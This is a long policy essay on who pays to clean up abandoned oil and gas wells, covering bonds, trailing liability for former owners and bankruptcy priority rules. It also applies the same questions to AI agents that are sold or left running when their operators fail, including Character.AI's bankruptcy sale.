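Legislators and regulators often set bonds at a fixed dollar amount and then don't update it. The federal minimums did not change for more than 60 years. In Texas, a blanket bond of $50,000 covers 11 to 99 wells, and the legislature hasn't changed the amounts since 1991, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. A company with 99 wells therefore provides about $505 a well, while plugging a 6,000-foot well costs about $96,000 at the state's average of about $16 a foot.

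A low bond is also hard to raise once a company is in trouble. The regulator must either accept a bond that is too small or demand the full amount and risk bankrupting the company, which would leave the state with the wells. Peter Morgan, a Sierra Club lawyer, told DeSmog that inadequate bonds discourage ECMC from enforcing its rules for this reason. Wyoming faced the same choice with Alpha and Arch.

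Before the 2024 rule, operators on federal land also had little financial reason to clean up, because the work cost an average of $71,000 per well and returned about $3,900 of the bond. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes companies that keep wells idle to put off the expense, and then go bankrupt. Regulators can press a healthy company to do the work by fining it or refusing its next permit, but these threats mean little to a company about to close.

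### Would full bonds drive out small producers?

Producers argue that full bonding would do more harm than good. Capital & Main reported that the industry in Colorado warned that much higher bonds could cause bankruptcies. Utah's two largest gas operators, KODA and Greylock (2026), told the state's regulator that companies should be able to spend their capital on production or plugging wells instead of tying it up in bonds. They have a point, because $71,000 held in a deposit account can't be spent on plugging a well this year. An extra bond could also delay clean-up by a responsible company that was about to do the work.

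The Texas study supports the industry's prediction that small firms would leave. It gives less support to the fear of lost production, because most of those firms' production moved to larger firms. But the bonds in Texas were small, and an insurer might treat a bond for the full clean-up cost very differently. The study doesn't show how much oil and gas would stay in the ground if every well had a $71,000 bond.

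A company may be unable to afford a clean-up bond because it is short of cash now or because its well will never earn enough to cover the clean-up. Suppose a well earns $6,000 a year after expenses and will cost $71,000 to clean up. Its owner would need almost 12 years to save that much. If the well has 20 good years left, the owner can eventually pay but may not be able to raise the money today, and a rule that demands it all at once would close a sound business. If the well has five years left, it will earn $30,000 at most, so a low bond keeps the owner in business only by leaving at least $41,000 of the cost to somebody else.

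Installments help a well's first owner if they start early. Colorado now requires companies to set up accounts for new wells and fill them in the first years of operation, when a well earns the most. This seems the best answer to the industry's objection, because it spares new companies a large payment before they have sold anything and still collects the money while they have it. It comes too late for old wells. Adam Peltz of the Environmental Defense Fund, who had praised Colorado's reform in 2022, told DeSmog two years later that bonds alone couldn't solve the problem, because many companies would never earn enough to close their own wells.

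## Can earlier owners be made to pay after a sale?

Many of the companies that can't afford to close their wells bought them, near the end of the wells' productive lives, from larger companies that could have paid for the clean-up. Trailing liability keeps those former owners responsible after the sale. The United States and Australia apply it to offshore oil and gas. When a US company sells a well on land, the clean-up duty usually stays with the buyer.

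### Why an old well is worth more to a weak buyer

Suppose an old well will earn another $40,000 after expenses and then cost $71,000 to clean up. A large company that keeps the well will have to pay for the clean-up, so it expects to lose $31,000. A small company that has posted a $2,500 bond can abandon the well when the oil runs out and lose only the bond, so the well is worth $37,500 to it. If the small company buys the well for $10,000, it makes $27,500, and the seller is $41,000 better off than if it had kept the well. Together they gain $68,500, which is the part of the clean-up bill that neither company pays.

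Carbon Tracker's *A New Theory of ARO Creditor Rights* calls a well "upside-down" when it will cost more to clean up than it will earn. (ARO stands for asset retirement obligation, the accounting term for a clean-up cost due later.) Companies often sell such wells to firms with little money.

Some sales of old wells are sound. Small companies often have lower running costs, and if the buyer could get $100,000 out of the same well, it would profit even after paying for the clean-up. But a regulator can't easily tell the two sales apart on the day the companies sign.

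A court can sometimes undo a deal that left a company with large debts and too little in return. But Macey, Baer and Drall (2026) point out in *Too Liable To Regulate* that the Bankruptcy Code covers only deals made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing, and that lawyers dispute what counts as a fair exchange. If a buyer keeps its wells going for three years before filing, the sale falls outside that limit.

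### What happened to wells after they changed hands

The best evidence on these sales comes from Armitage and colleagues, who traced the operators of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. They chose states whose records also show earlier operators, because commercial databases usually list only the latest. Together the four states produce about 45% of US oil and gas, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary.

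The University of Michigan's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* reports that about 8% of wells, or 20,000 to 30,000, changed operators in a typical year, not counting large mergers and transfers within a company. Wells at the 25th percentile of estimated future revenue were about two percentage points more likely to change hands in a given year than wells at the 75th. The most valuable quarter of wells tended to go to buyers larger than the seller, and the rest to smaller ones.

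The study compared wells that changed hands after the age of 15 with wells of similar age, depth, location and production history that had not, checking on them five to ten years later. Among wells that no longer produced, the share that operators had plugged after five years was five percentage points lower for transferred wells. The gap depended on who bought the well. The figures below are approximate and compare each group with wells that a large firm kept.

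| Original operator | Change in the chance of plugging if it kept the well | Change if it sold to a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm | Baseline | −9 points |
| Medium firm | −3 points | −9 points |
| Small firm | −4 points | −13 points |

Small firms plug fewer wells than large firms do, even among wells they have owned from the start, but the gap is more than twice as large for wells they bought from a large firm. The sale itself may be responsible, or large firms may know which wells are worst, in ways the records don't show, and sell those. Armitage said on a podcast by Resources for the Future, a research institute, that the analysis doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of a sale.

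Wells that were transferred produced about as much oil and gas afterwards as wells that weren't, and they were more likely to be producing at all. Industry groups could fairly cite this as a sign that small operators keep old wells profitable for longer. But the results would look the same if small operators kept wells producing a little to delay plugging them.

### One company with 68,000 old wells

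Diversified Energy has bought more old wells than any other US company. When Macey and colleagues collected their data, it owned roughly 68,000, more than the next five producers combined. Its active wells averaged 711 barrels of oil equivalent each, compared with 103,645 for those of the 25 largest US producers. About 23,000 of its wells produced no gas between 2021 and 2023.

Macey and colleagues multiplied the number of wells in each state by that state's average plugging cost and estimated that plugging them all would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, or around $50,000 a well. Diversified's revenue in 2023 was $1.05 billion.

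The company, by contrast, says it buys mature wells, extends their lives through better maintenance, and pays for plugging out of the income. It says it uses its own crews, which cost less than outside contractors. In its accounts, it valued the whole obligation at about $500 million at the end of 2023, assuming a lower cost per well and spreading the work into the 2090s. Discounting over such a long period makes the obligation look much smaller. At 5% interest, a $25,000 job due in 50 years counts as about $2,200 today.

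This plan depends on the wells earning money for decades, and about a third of them had already stopped producing gas. The low cost per well is also doubtful. EHN's *What happens if the largest owner of oil and gas wells goes bankrupt* cites the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank critical of the company, which found that a Diversified subsidiary secured federal money to plug other companies' orphan wells at more than six times the cost per well that Diversified sets aside for its own. Government jobs may involve harder wells and more paperwork, but those probably don't fully explain a sixfold difference.

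In 2021, Pennsylvania's regulator agreed that Diversified had to plug only 50 abandoned wells a year in the state. Macey and colleagues calculate that plugging all its Pennsylvania wells at that pace would take about 740 years. Diversified says it has since increased its total to about 200 of its own wells a year, but plugging all 68,000 at that rate would still take 340 years. Macey and colleagues call such a company "too liable to regulate" because regulators are afraid of bankrupting it, as in Colorado.

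About a quarter of Diversified's wells, roughly 17,000, came from major producers. Chevron and EQT, a large gas company, both sold it many ageing wells, and landowners have sued EQT, alleging that it knew Diversified couldn't afford to plug them. Trailing liability would give regulators a solvent company to pursue for those 17,000 wells. It would help less with the rest, whose former owners may be no richer than Diversified.

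### Offshore, the seller stays liable

The rule in US federal waters is much tougher on sellers. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) sets the bonds for offshore leases. Under the regulations described in its *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), a company that sells its share of an oil lease stays liable for any clean-up duty that arose before or during its ownership. Liability is joint and several, so the government can require any one of the responsible companies to do the whole clean-up.

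A former owner isn't responsible for what later owners build. Suppose a company installs a platform with six wells and sells it to a buyer that drills four more. If the buyer fails, the government can order the seller to remove the platform and plug the first six wells, but not the other four.

Chevron, for example, reported a loss of value of nearly $4 billion for the last quarter of 2023, partly because a company that had bought its wells in the Gulf of Mexico went bankrupt, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. The loss also reflected tighter rules in California, so the Gulf wells account for only some of it.

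Since 2009, more than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt. BOEM attributes the recent rise in losses to properties with no former owner who could be made to pay. This is good evidence that trailing liability protects the public as long as a solvent former owner exists, but that it can't replace bonds everywhere.

### Should a rich former owner excuse the present one from a bond?

In 2015, the Government Accountability Office found that bonds and other guarantees covered less than 8% of an estimated $38.2 billion in offshore clean-up costs, mainly because regulators had waived the extra bonds. BOEM's 2024 rule was meant to close much of that gap. It requires an extra bond unless the present owners have an investment-grade credit rating or the oil and gas left in the lease is worth at least three times the clean-up cost. Having a rich former owner no longer exempts the present owners.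 BOEM expected the rule to raise $6.9 billion in new guarantees.

Industry groups and several states sued in June 2024, and the court paused the case in April 2025 at both sides' request. BOEM hasn't yet demanded the new bonds. In March 2026, it proposed a replacement that would let a lessee skip the extra bond if any former owner liable for the clean-up has a rating of BB− or better, three steps below the present minimum. Any bond still required would be large enough to cover the full clean-up cost in 50% of cases instead of 70%. BOEM estimates that the changes would reduce companies' financial burden by about $6.2 billion.

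BOEM argues that when a solvent former owner exists, a bond mostly protects that company, not the taxpayer. Sellers can protect themselves, and some already require the buyer to post a bond or pay into a trust fund at the time of sale. A coalition that includes the Independent Petroleum Association of America (2026) says the proposal corrects "fatal flaws" in the 2024 rule.

Offshore clean-up may be decades away, and a former owner could default before then. BOEM calculates that 0.87% of companies rated BB− default within a year, compared with 0.21% at the present minimum rating. It considers this acceptable because it checks companies at least annually. But if the 0.87% rate held for ten years, about 8% of such companies would default. BOEM could demand a bond when a former owner's rating fell, but the present owner might not be able to buy one, since it had needed the former owner's credit.

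Danenberger (2026), a former federal offshore regulator, wants the government to settle the legal limits of former owners' liability before it relaxes the bond requirements. That sequence seems right, since liability that a former owner can contest for years is a poor substitute for bond money. BOEM closed public comments on May 15, 2026, and the 2024 rule stays on the books unless a final rule replaces it. The Interior Department completed the merger of its two offshore bureaus in July (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

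### W&T Offshore and its insurers

When the insurers behind offshore bonds become nervous, they can demand more collateral. Insurers demanded about $250 million more from W&T Offshore, a Houston oil producer, according to Offshore magazine's *W&T Offshore asks federal court to stop insurance companies' $250-million demand*. W&T sued in August 2024, saying that it had paid every agreed premium and that its finances hadn't materially changed. It later accused five insurers of conspiring to raise premiums and collateral. Two of them countersued for breach of contract.

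In June 2025, two of W&T's largest insurers settled. Under the terms in *W&T Announces Settlement Agreement with Majority of Surety Providers* (2025), they withdrew their demands and can't ask for more collateral or raise premiums until after December 31, 2026. In March 2026, a federal judge refused two other insurers about $105 million in collateral, approving a report that described their fears as speculation, according to Law360. That decision concerned interim relief, and W&T has said that it won't have to post collateral, if at all, until the court decides the case itself.

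W&T has mostly won so far, but the case supports part of the industry's complaint about bonds. An insurer that suddenly demands collateral can take money from a company that is still paying its premiums and operating its wells.

A seller that relies on the buyer's bond also depends on the insurer behind it. In 2024, W&T replaced a $5,075,000 bond on one Gulf lease. BOEM's record names two other companies alongside the government as parties the bond protects. The new insurer was Indemnity National, which also writes most of West Virginia's coal bonds. When a large coal operator collapsed there in 2020, the state chose not to claim the operator's bonds because officials thought this would probably bankrupt Indemnity National.

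### The Northern Endeavour

The *Northern Endeavour*, an oil production ship in the Timor Sea about 550 kilometers from Darwin, is an Australian example of what can happen when the seller keeps no responsibility after a sale. Woodside, one of the country's largest energy companies, operated the ship from 1999 and sold it in 2016 to Northern Oil & Gas Australia, a small private company with no other producing field.

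In July 2019, the offshore safety regulator stopped production because corrosion had made the ship dangerous. The new owner lost its only income, went into administration that September and was in liquidation by February 2020. The government had to keep the ship safe and then arrange to remove it and plug the wells, and it had no clear legal way to make Woodside pay.

Parliament instead imposed a levy of 48 Australian cents on each barrel of oil equivalent that companies produce offshore, to last until the government has recovered its costs. Woodside and its competitors all pay it, though the competitors had no part in the sale.

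Parliament also changed the law in 2021 to let the government order a former titleholder to do the clean-up if nobody else will. The government can also order related companies to do it, as well as others that profited significantly from the project or could influence how it met its duties. A buyer also needs approval to take control of a company that holds a title, so it can't avoid scrutiny by buying the company instead of the oil field. The new liability applies only to companies that gave up a title from January 2021 onwards, so it doesn't cover Woodside's sale.

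### Careful sellers and blocked sales

Trailing liability can make selling the upside-down well unprofitable. If the buyer is certain to walk away, the seller expects to pay $68,500 after the sale, which turns its gain of $41,000 into a loss of $27,500. If the seller finds a stronger buyer with only a 10% chance of failing, it expects to pay $6,850. The seller therefore has a reason to check a buyer's finances. It can often do this better than a regulator because it knows the asset and can refuse to sign.

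However, the seller can't make the buyer careful. If the buyer lets equipment rust for 15 years, the seller may inherit a much more expensive job. The seller can ask for inspection rights or a trust fund in the contract, but small buyers may find these terms too expensive, and some useful sales won't happen.

California has tried a different remedy. Since January 2024, it has required buyers of low-producing wells to provide a guarantee for the full clean-up cost before the transfer. Carbon Tracker found that transfers of such wells fell substantially, but the drop doesn't show how many of the lost sales would have been good ones.

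Armitage distinguishes two reasons small firms might pay more for a bond. If they pay more because they are more likely to go bankrupt, the high price is working as intended. If they pay more because insurers can't tell sound small firms from weak ones, the rule will also stop sound firms from buying. Nobody has yet measured how much each reason contributes to the price.

### A fleet of AI agents sold to a shell company

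Suppose a marketing company no longer wants its 200 AI agents, which write to customers and buy advertising. Shutting them down properly, which includes finding and revoking their credentials, would cost $20,000. A newly formed shell company offers $50,000 for them and would have $1,000 left after the purchase. The agents can be expected to do $300,000 of harm to strangers before they stop.

Without trailing liability, the marketing company sells, because it receives $50,000 and avoids a $20,000 bill. If it stays liable for the harm, selling costs it about $250,000 on average, so it shuts the agents down instead. It could still sell to a financially sound buyer. If there is a 5% chance that the buyer can't pay, the seller's expected liability is $15,000, which leaves it $35,000 of the price.

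For AI agents, the earlier owner is the operator that deployed and then sold them. Identifying that operator is harder than identifying a past holder of an oil lease. Governments record who has held each lease, and Armitage's team could trace wells through state operator numbers, but no comparable register exists for AI agents. A seller could hand over a wallet key and a server password without leaving a public record. It could also put the agents in a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary, so that the agents' legal owner stays the same. A rule for agents would need to cover changes of control, as Australia's now does.

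A rule for agents would also have to define which agents the seller is liable for. The offshore rule covers only equipment that existed on the day of the sale. Unlike platforms, agents can copy themselves, and a buyer can quickly rewrite them. The seller could fairly remain liable for the agents it handed over and for copies they make on their own. If the buyer gives them new instructions or a different model, the buyer should be mainly responsible for the resulting harm.

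AI agents have a large advantage over wells because stopping one needn't be permanent. The seller can end the running agents, revoke their credentials and sell only the code and the customer list. The buyer then starts its own agents under its own accounts. Releasing sellers that do this from later liability would spare them an open-ended duty and prevent a forgotten agent from passing to a buyer that doesn't know it exists. It wouldn't stop a shell company from buying the code and running the same agents carelessly, so the release should also require the buyer to show that it has money or insurance.

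A seller that hands over running agents should keep the duty to shut them down until somebody has done so, as with a well. This is only fair if the seller keeps some means of stopping them, such as a password, which a thief could steal. Liability for harm should probably end sooner, perhaps after two or three years, because the agents and their surroundings will have changed so much by then. But a seller could abuse any fixed date by selling to a shell company and quietly paying its server bills until the date had passed.

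A developer shouldn't count as an earlier owner merely because the agents run on its model. Offshore liability applies to companies that held the lease, not to firms that made the drilling equipment, and the developer of a downloaded model neither chose the buyer nor earned anything from the sale. A developer that ran the agents itself and then sold them is an operator like any other. A developer that still supplies the model through a paid account after the sale is harder to classify. It earns money from the agents and can cut them off, so an Australian-style test of profit and influence might well cover it. But its current ability to cut them off is a better reason to hold it responsible, and that reason would apply even if the agents had never been sold.

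## What happens to clean-up duties and running agents in bankruptcy?

Trailing liability matters when the present owner can't pay, and by then the owner is often in bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law sets the order in which creditors get a failed firm's remaining money and property, known as its estate. If clean-up comes late in that order, the estate may have nothing left to pay for it.

In the United States, a bankrupt firm first pays lenders with collateral, using the proceeds of whatever it pledged to them. It then pays the costs of the bankruptcy itself, such as lawyers' fees and rent since the filing, followed by some unpaid wages and taxes. Ordinary creditors come next, including suppliers and anyone the firm harmed before it filed. Creditors of equal rank share what is left in proportion to their claims. Shareholders usually get nothing.

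Take a failed oil company with $2 million in assets. It owes $1.5 million to a bank that has security over everything and $1 million to suppliers, and its wells need $1 million of clean-up. Legal fees aside, the result depends on how the law classifies the clean-up:

| Clean-up counts as | Clean-up gets | Bank gets | Suppliers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary debt | $250,000 | $1.5 million | $250,000 |
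| A cost of the bankruptcy | $500,000 | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| A duty that comes before all debts | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |

US courts have treated clean-up as an ordinary debt in some cases and as a cost of the bankruptcy in others. Canadian courts make the estate clean up before it pays anyone.

### A clean-up order that turned into a debt

William Kovacs ran Chem-Dyne, a company with a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. The state sued over the pollution, and in 1979 Kovacs signed a settlement that required him and his companies to stop polluting, remove the waste and pay $75,000 for harm to wildlife. They didn't comply, so Ohio had a court appoint a receiver to take over the site and Kovacs's assets. Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy, and Ohio tried to claim part of his future income for the clean-up.

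In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that bankruptcy could cancel Kovacs's duty to clean up a site. A receiver had taken control of the site, so Kovacs could no longer clean it up himself, and Ohio wanted only money from him. The court therefore treated his duty as a debt. Ohio might have done better if it had prosecuted Kovacs and left him in charge of the site.

The court did not hold that bankruptcy cancels an order to stop polluting, and it said that anyone who took over the site, including a buyer, would have to obey Ohio's environmental laws. Justice O'Connor (1985) added in a separate opinion that the state could still pursue the debtor's assets. A state can strengthen its claim by passing a law that gives it a lien on the polluter's property.

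### Can a trustee walk away from toxic oil?

A trustee collects a bankrupt firm's assets and distributes the proceeds to its creditors. The Bankruptcy Code lets the trustee abandon property that is worthless or costs the estate more than it brings in.

Quanta Resources, a waste-oil processor, had accepted more than 470,000 gallons of oil contaminated with cancer-causing PCBs at sites in New York and New Jersey. After the company went bankrupt in 1981, its trustee couldn't sell the New York site and abandoned it, withdrawing the 24-hour guards and shutting down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million decontaminating the site.

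In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the trustee could not do this. A trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law or regulation that is reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The majority reasoned that courts had limited abandonment before Congress wrote it into the code in 1978, and presumed that Congress meant to keep such limits. In one earlier case, a trustee had to deal with worthless barges because leaving them would have blocked a shipping channel.

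Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, replied that the code contains no such exception and that three scattered cases hardly amount to settled law. He also thought that the states' real aim was money, and that making the estate pay for a full clean-up would put them ahead of other creditors, a priority Congress had not given them.

In a footnote, the majority called the exception narrow and limited it to "imminent and identifiable harm". The court left open whether New York could recover its $2.5 million from the estate. Midlantic therefore restricts what a trustee may abandon, but it can't help much when the estate has no money.

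### Redwater: duties before debts

Redwater, an Alberta oil and gas company, went bankrupt in 2015 with 127 wells, pipelines and facilities, according to Siskinds' *Supreme Court of Canada Orders Trustee in Bankruptcy to Comply*. Most of its wells were dry, and closing them would have cost millions of dollars more than they were worth. The trustee planned to sell the valuable sites to pay creditors and disowned the rest. Alberta's energy regulator ordered the trustee to close the disowned sites.

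In *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada sided with the regulator, five to two. Canadian law protects trustees from having to pay for clean-up themselves, but the majority held that this does not release the estate. It also held that the closure orders were duties to the public and nearby landowners, not debts, so they were not ranked among creditors' claims. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the court did not consider the regulator a creditor because the regulator had nothing to gain for itself. The money from selling Redwater's assets had to go to clean-up first. The dissenting judges thought that federal bankruptcy law let the trustee walk away from the wells and that the orders were ordinary claims.

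US and Canadian judges faced much the same question of whether a clean-up order is really a demand for money. In Kovacs, the state had taken over the site and was asking for money, while in Redwater, the regulator was telling whoever held the licenses to do the work.

The Redwater ruling hurt banks, which now rank behind clean-up costs that can exceed the value of the company. But it gives them a reason to check a borrower's old wells before they lend, and few other creditors are as able to do this. *Redwater Reigns* (Cameron, Williams and Ferguson, 2023) reports that Saskatchewan's appeal court has since applied the ruling in that province.

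Canada had already tried a weaker remedy, a federal law that gives governments first claim on contaminated land to recover their clean-up costs. *The Mess We're In* (Schaaf, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a talk by Anna Lund, a law professor at the University of Alberta, who explained that the law achieves little because contaminated land is worth little and oil companies usually lease the surface instead of owning it. Lund also warned that companies might find a way around Redwater. Canadian courts increasingly let a buyer take over a failed company while moving its unwanted liabilities into an empty shell, which couldn't pay for a clean-up. No court had yet allowed this for clean-up duties.

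### What was left for Midland, Texas

Redwater's approach would have helped the city of Midland, Texas. In 2003, Midland found salt in the groundwater beneath a ranch it had bought as a future water supply. It blamed Heritage Standard, a small oil company whose disposal well had leaked there. In September 2010, the state told the company to map the pollution fully. Less than a week later, Heritage filed for bankruptcy. A failed attempt to drill for gas had left it $11.6 million in debt.

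Midland claimed $6.5 million. Under the settlement the court approved in 2013, Heritage set aside $1.025 million, about 16% of Midland's claim, for the groundwater and its unplugged wells. The state spent all of it, plus $462,000 from its own clean-up fund. Midland has since taken over the clean-up, which could cost it up to $9 million, and Heritage left six orphan wells, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

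Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer who had no part in the case, told Inside Climate News that little money is often left by the time a bankruptcy gets to environmental costs. Heritage's estate still had some money, and the judge wrote that the settlement benefited the estate by capping claims that "could have all but eliminated recoveries for certain creditors". The cap left more money for lenders and suppliers, and Midland's residents are paying the environmental costs above it.

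A case like this at least has a court, a list of creditors and somebody in charge. Dwayne Purvis, an energy consultant quoted in the same article, said that small oil companies commonly fold without filing for bankruptcy. A two-person start-up with a few AI agents could do the same, and then no trustee would look at its servers.

### The first weeks of an AI company's bankruptcy

Suppose the company in the shopkeeper's case had filed for Chapter 7 liquidation instead of dissolving. A trustee would take control of its bank accounts, contracts, code and passwords. The business would have to stop unless the court allowed the trustee to run it for a while.

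The agent, however, would keep checking prices until somebody turned it off. A bankrupt company has to list its assets on a standard form, which has lines for websites, licenses and customer lists but none for software that is still running. If the founders have forgotten the agent, the trustee will probably first learn of it from a hosting bill or a shopkeeper's complaint.

Bankruptcy can keep an agent running longer. Filing triggers an automatic stay, which prevents creditors from collecting debts from before the filing or seizing the company's property without the court's permission. A host that suspends the company's server over an unpaid bill therefore risks violating the stay. In a liquidation, the law treats the hosting contract as rejected if the trustee hasn't adopted it within 60 days, and the host can then stop the service. A forgotten agent could run for up to two extra months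 as a result.

Model developers may face similar limits. Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) raises the question of whether AI vendors could count as utilities in bankruptcy. A utility can't cut off a bankrupt customer merely because of old unpaid bills, as long as the customer gives security for new ones. If courts extended that rule to AI models, a developer would find it harder to end an agent's access just because its operator had gone bankrupt.

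During the stay, governments can still go to court to stop the agent from violating safety, fraud and consumer protection laws, but they can't use this exception to collect money ahead of other creditors. The shopkeeper would need the bankruptcy court's permission to sue the company, but she could write to the trustee and the host on the first day.

### Who has a reason to stop the agents?

| | Power to stop an agent | Reason to stop it | Reason not to |
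|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Full, once they have the passwords | New harm can cost the estate money | The agent may earn money or attract a buyer |
| Secured lender | None directly | Spending by the agent eats into the collateral | A working system may sell for more |
| Host | Full, but the stay makes it risky | Unpaid bills and complaints | A prepaid account, or fear of breaking the stay |
| Model's developer | Only if the agent uses its paid service | Unpaid bills and bad publicity | Fear of breaking the stay |
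| Regulator | Through a court order | Public safety | It may not know that the agent exists |

The trustee has the most authority but may have little reason to search for running agents. In a liquidation, the trustee is paid a percentage of the money that goes to creditors, so finding an agent that owns nothing earns the trustee nothing. An agent with a large wallet, like the surviving one from Spore.fun with its $114,072, would be well worth a day's search if somebody could supply the key.

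The better reason to search is that an agent could still do harm. Since 1968, US courts have treated damage from negligence in running a bankrupt business as an expense of the bankruptcy, which is paid before ordinary debts. Suppose the estate has $100,000 to pay both kinds of claims and $1 million of ordinary debts, including the shopkeeper's $40,000. If the agent took down her shop before the filing, she would get 10 cents on the dollar, or $4,000. If the trustee's negligence let the agent take it down after the filing, she could get the full $40,000, leaving less for the other creditors.

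That gives creditors, as well as the trustee, a reason to want the agent shut down. But the shopkeeper would have to show that the trustee was careless, and the trustee may have a good defense if nobody told them about the agent. No court seems to have applied this rule to an AI agent.

### What can a trustee sell?

A bankrupt company's estate contains only what the company owned, and many AI companies own less than their customers think. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes companies that have adapted a licensed model with their own data from companies that only access someone else's model over the internet. A company that adapted a model may own its adaptations but not the underlying model, while a company with only access has a contract and perhaps little else to sell.

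Courts have held that a company may be unable to transfer a non-exclusive license without the licensor's consent. In some parts of the United States, including Delaware, a bankrupt company may not even be able to keep such a license for its own use, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026). A developer could therefore have a say in who takes over agents that run on its model, and could refuse a buyer with no money or no plan to supervise them. The developer would have much less say if the model were open-weight and its license let anyone use it.

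A trustee can usually sell an asset "free and clear", meaning that old debts and claims stay with the estate instead of passing to the buyer. This raises the price, which helps creditors. It also means that someone harmed by an agent before the sale normally has to seek payment from the sale money along with other creditors, and can't pursue the agent's new owner. The new owner would be responsible for what the agent did after the sale, just as Kovacs's successor would have had to obey Ohio's pollution laws.

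### Character.AI

As of June 2026, Morgan Lewis found almost no bankruptcy cases that offered guidance on AI assets. Builder.ai failed in 2025, but that case mostly concerned alleged fraud, including claims that people were doing work the company attributed to AI.

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Its Character.AI service, which lets people talk to AI characters, had about 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that families had sued, alleging that the company's chatbots contributed to their children's suicides and self-harm, and that the chief executive told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating. The company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026,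 *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

Character.AI is the closest case so far to a bankruptcy with AI systems still running, though its chatbots mainly talk, so most are not agents that act on their own. The company chose Chapter 11, which lets the existing managers stay in charge, and according to a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), nobody had asked for a trustee. The chatbots stayed online throughout.

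The chatbots were also much of what the company had to sell. In mid-November, a buyer called Smirks and Pangs signed a contract for about $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). At the auction, it raised its bid to $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with other consideration. That would buy the app, the brand, the AI models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. Switching the chatbots off in October would have driven away the users and, presumably, most of the bidders.

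According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), an investment fund set up the buyer in November 2026, and the court hearing on whether to approve the sales was scheduled for December 7 and 8. Setting up a new company for one purchase is common in bankruptcy sales and is not a sign of bad faith, but the buyer's ability to pay for future harm depends on how much money the fund leaves in it.

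The main public dispute about the sale was over data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling users' information, and that the draft sale contract included none of them. US bankruptcy law provides for an ombudsman to protect consumers' privacy in some sales, but it has no equivalent official to check what a company's AI systems are still doing and whether the buyer can supervise them. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's chief executive said that users' safety had remained a priority and that the new owner was committed to the same standards.

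### Could the Midlantic rule reach a running agent?

No court has decided whether Midlantic prevents a trustee from abandoning an AI agent that is still acting, but there is a fair argument that it should. Like Quanta's leaking tanks, the agent can belong to the estate, have no value to creditors and be harming strangers. If it is already knocking a shop offline, the harm is imminent and identifiable, as Midlantic's footnote requires.

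Rehnquist's objections to requiring a clean-up of Quanta's site are weaker when the task is shutting down an agent. He worried about spending creditors' money, but revoking a few credentials and ending a process might take only an hour of work, whereas Quanta's clean-up cost $2.5 million. He was also open to a narrower exception for an emergency that only the trustee could prevent, such as dynamite on a furnace in a school basement. New York could send its own crew to Quanta's site, but if a trustee holds the only key to an agent's server or wallet, perhaps nobody else can act in time.

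Midlantic is hard to apply to AI agents because it applies only if there is a state law to enforce. Environmental laws tell whoever holds toxic waste what to do with it, but few laws tell the holder of an AI agent to switch it off. The law must also protect health or safety, and lost sales threaten neither. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots comes closer to qualifying, because it requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Midlantic might well cover a trustee who abandoned a chatbot that was still talking to teenagers, with nobody to maintain that protocol. It probably wouldn't cover the price-checking agent. It probably wouldn't cover a dormant agent with working credentials either, since a court could call the danger speculative.

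A law requiring operators to shut down their agents before they close would strengthen the case. Under the reasoning in Kovacs, such a duty would be hard to treat as a debt, because the trustee can still carry it out at almost no cost. In Canada, if a regulator enforced the duty on the public's behalf, Redwater suggests that it would have to be met before the banks were paid. Neither ruling would give the shopkeeper's $40,000 claim higher priority, because shutting down the agent is a closure cost, while her claim is for compensation for harm, which remains a debt.

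Midlantic also depends on somebody knowing that the property exists. When a case closes, any listed property that the trustee hasn't dealt with goes back to the company, but unlisted property stays in the estate, which by then has no trustee. A forgotten agent could therefore belong to the estate of a bankruptcy that ended years ago, and someone would have to persuade the court to reopen the case before a trustee could take charge of the agent.

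## Who pays when no responsible firm is left?

When a failed firm's estate is empty and no former owner is liable, the money for clean-up has to come from taxpayers or from the firms still in the industry. Until somebody pays, the people who live next to the damage have to live with it.

*Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi and Cilento, 2026) cites an estimate that about 4.6 million Americans live within a kilometer of a documented orphan well. In CP24's *Fears grow in Alberta as orphan well crisis could leave taxpayers on hook* (2026), a farmer describes working around a rusting storage tank and idle pipelines on her land. Energy companies owe Alberta's rural communities more than C$250 million in property taxes, according to CTV News' *Alberta's abandoned oil and gas wells have skyrocketed in number* (2026). Other residents have to make up that money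 or go without the services it would have bought.

### Taxpayers: the US program of 2021

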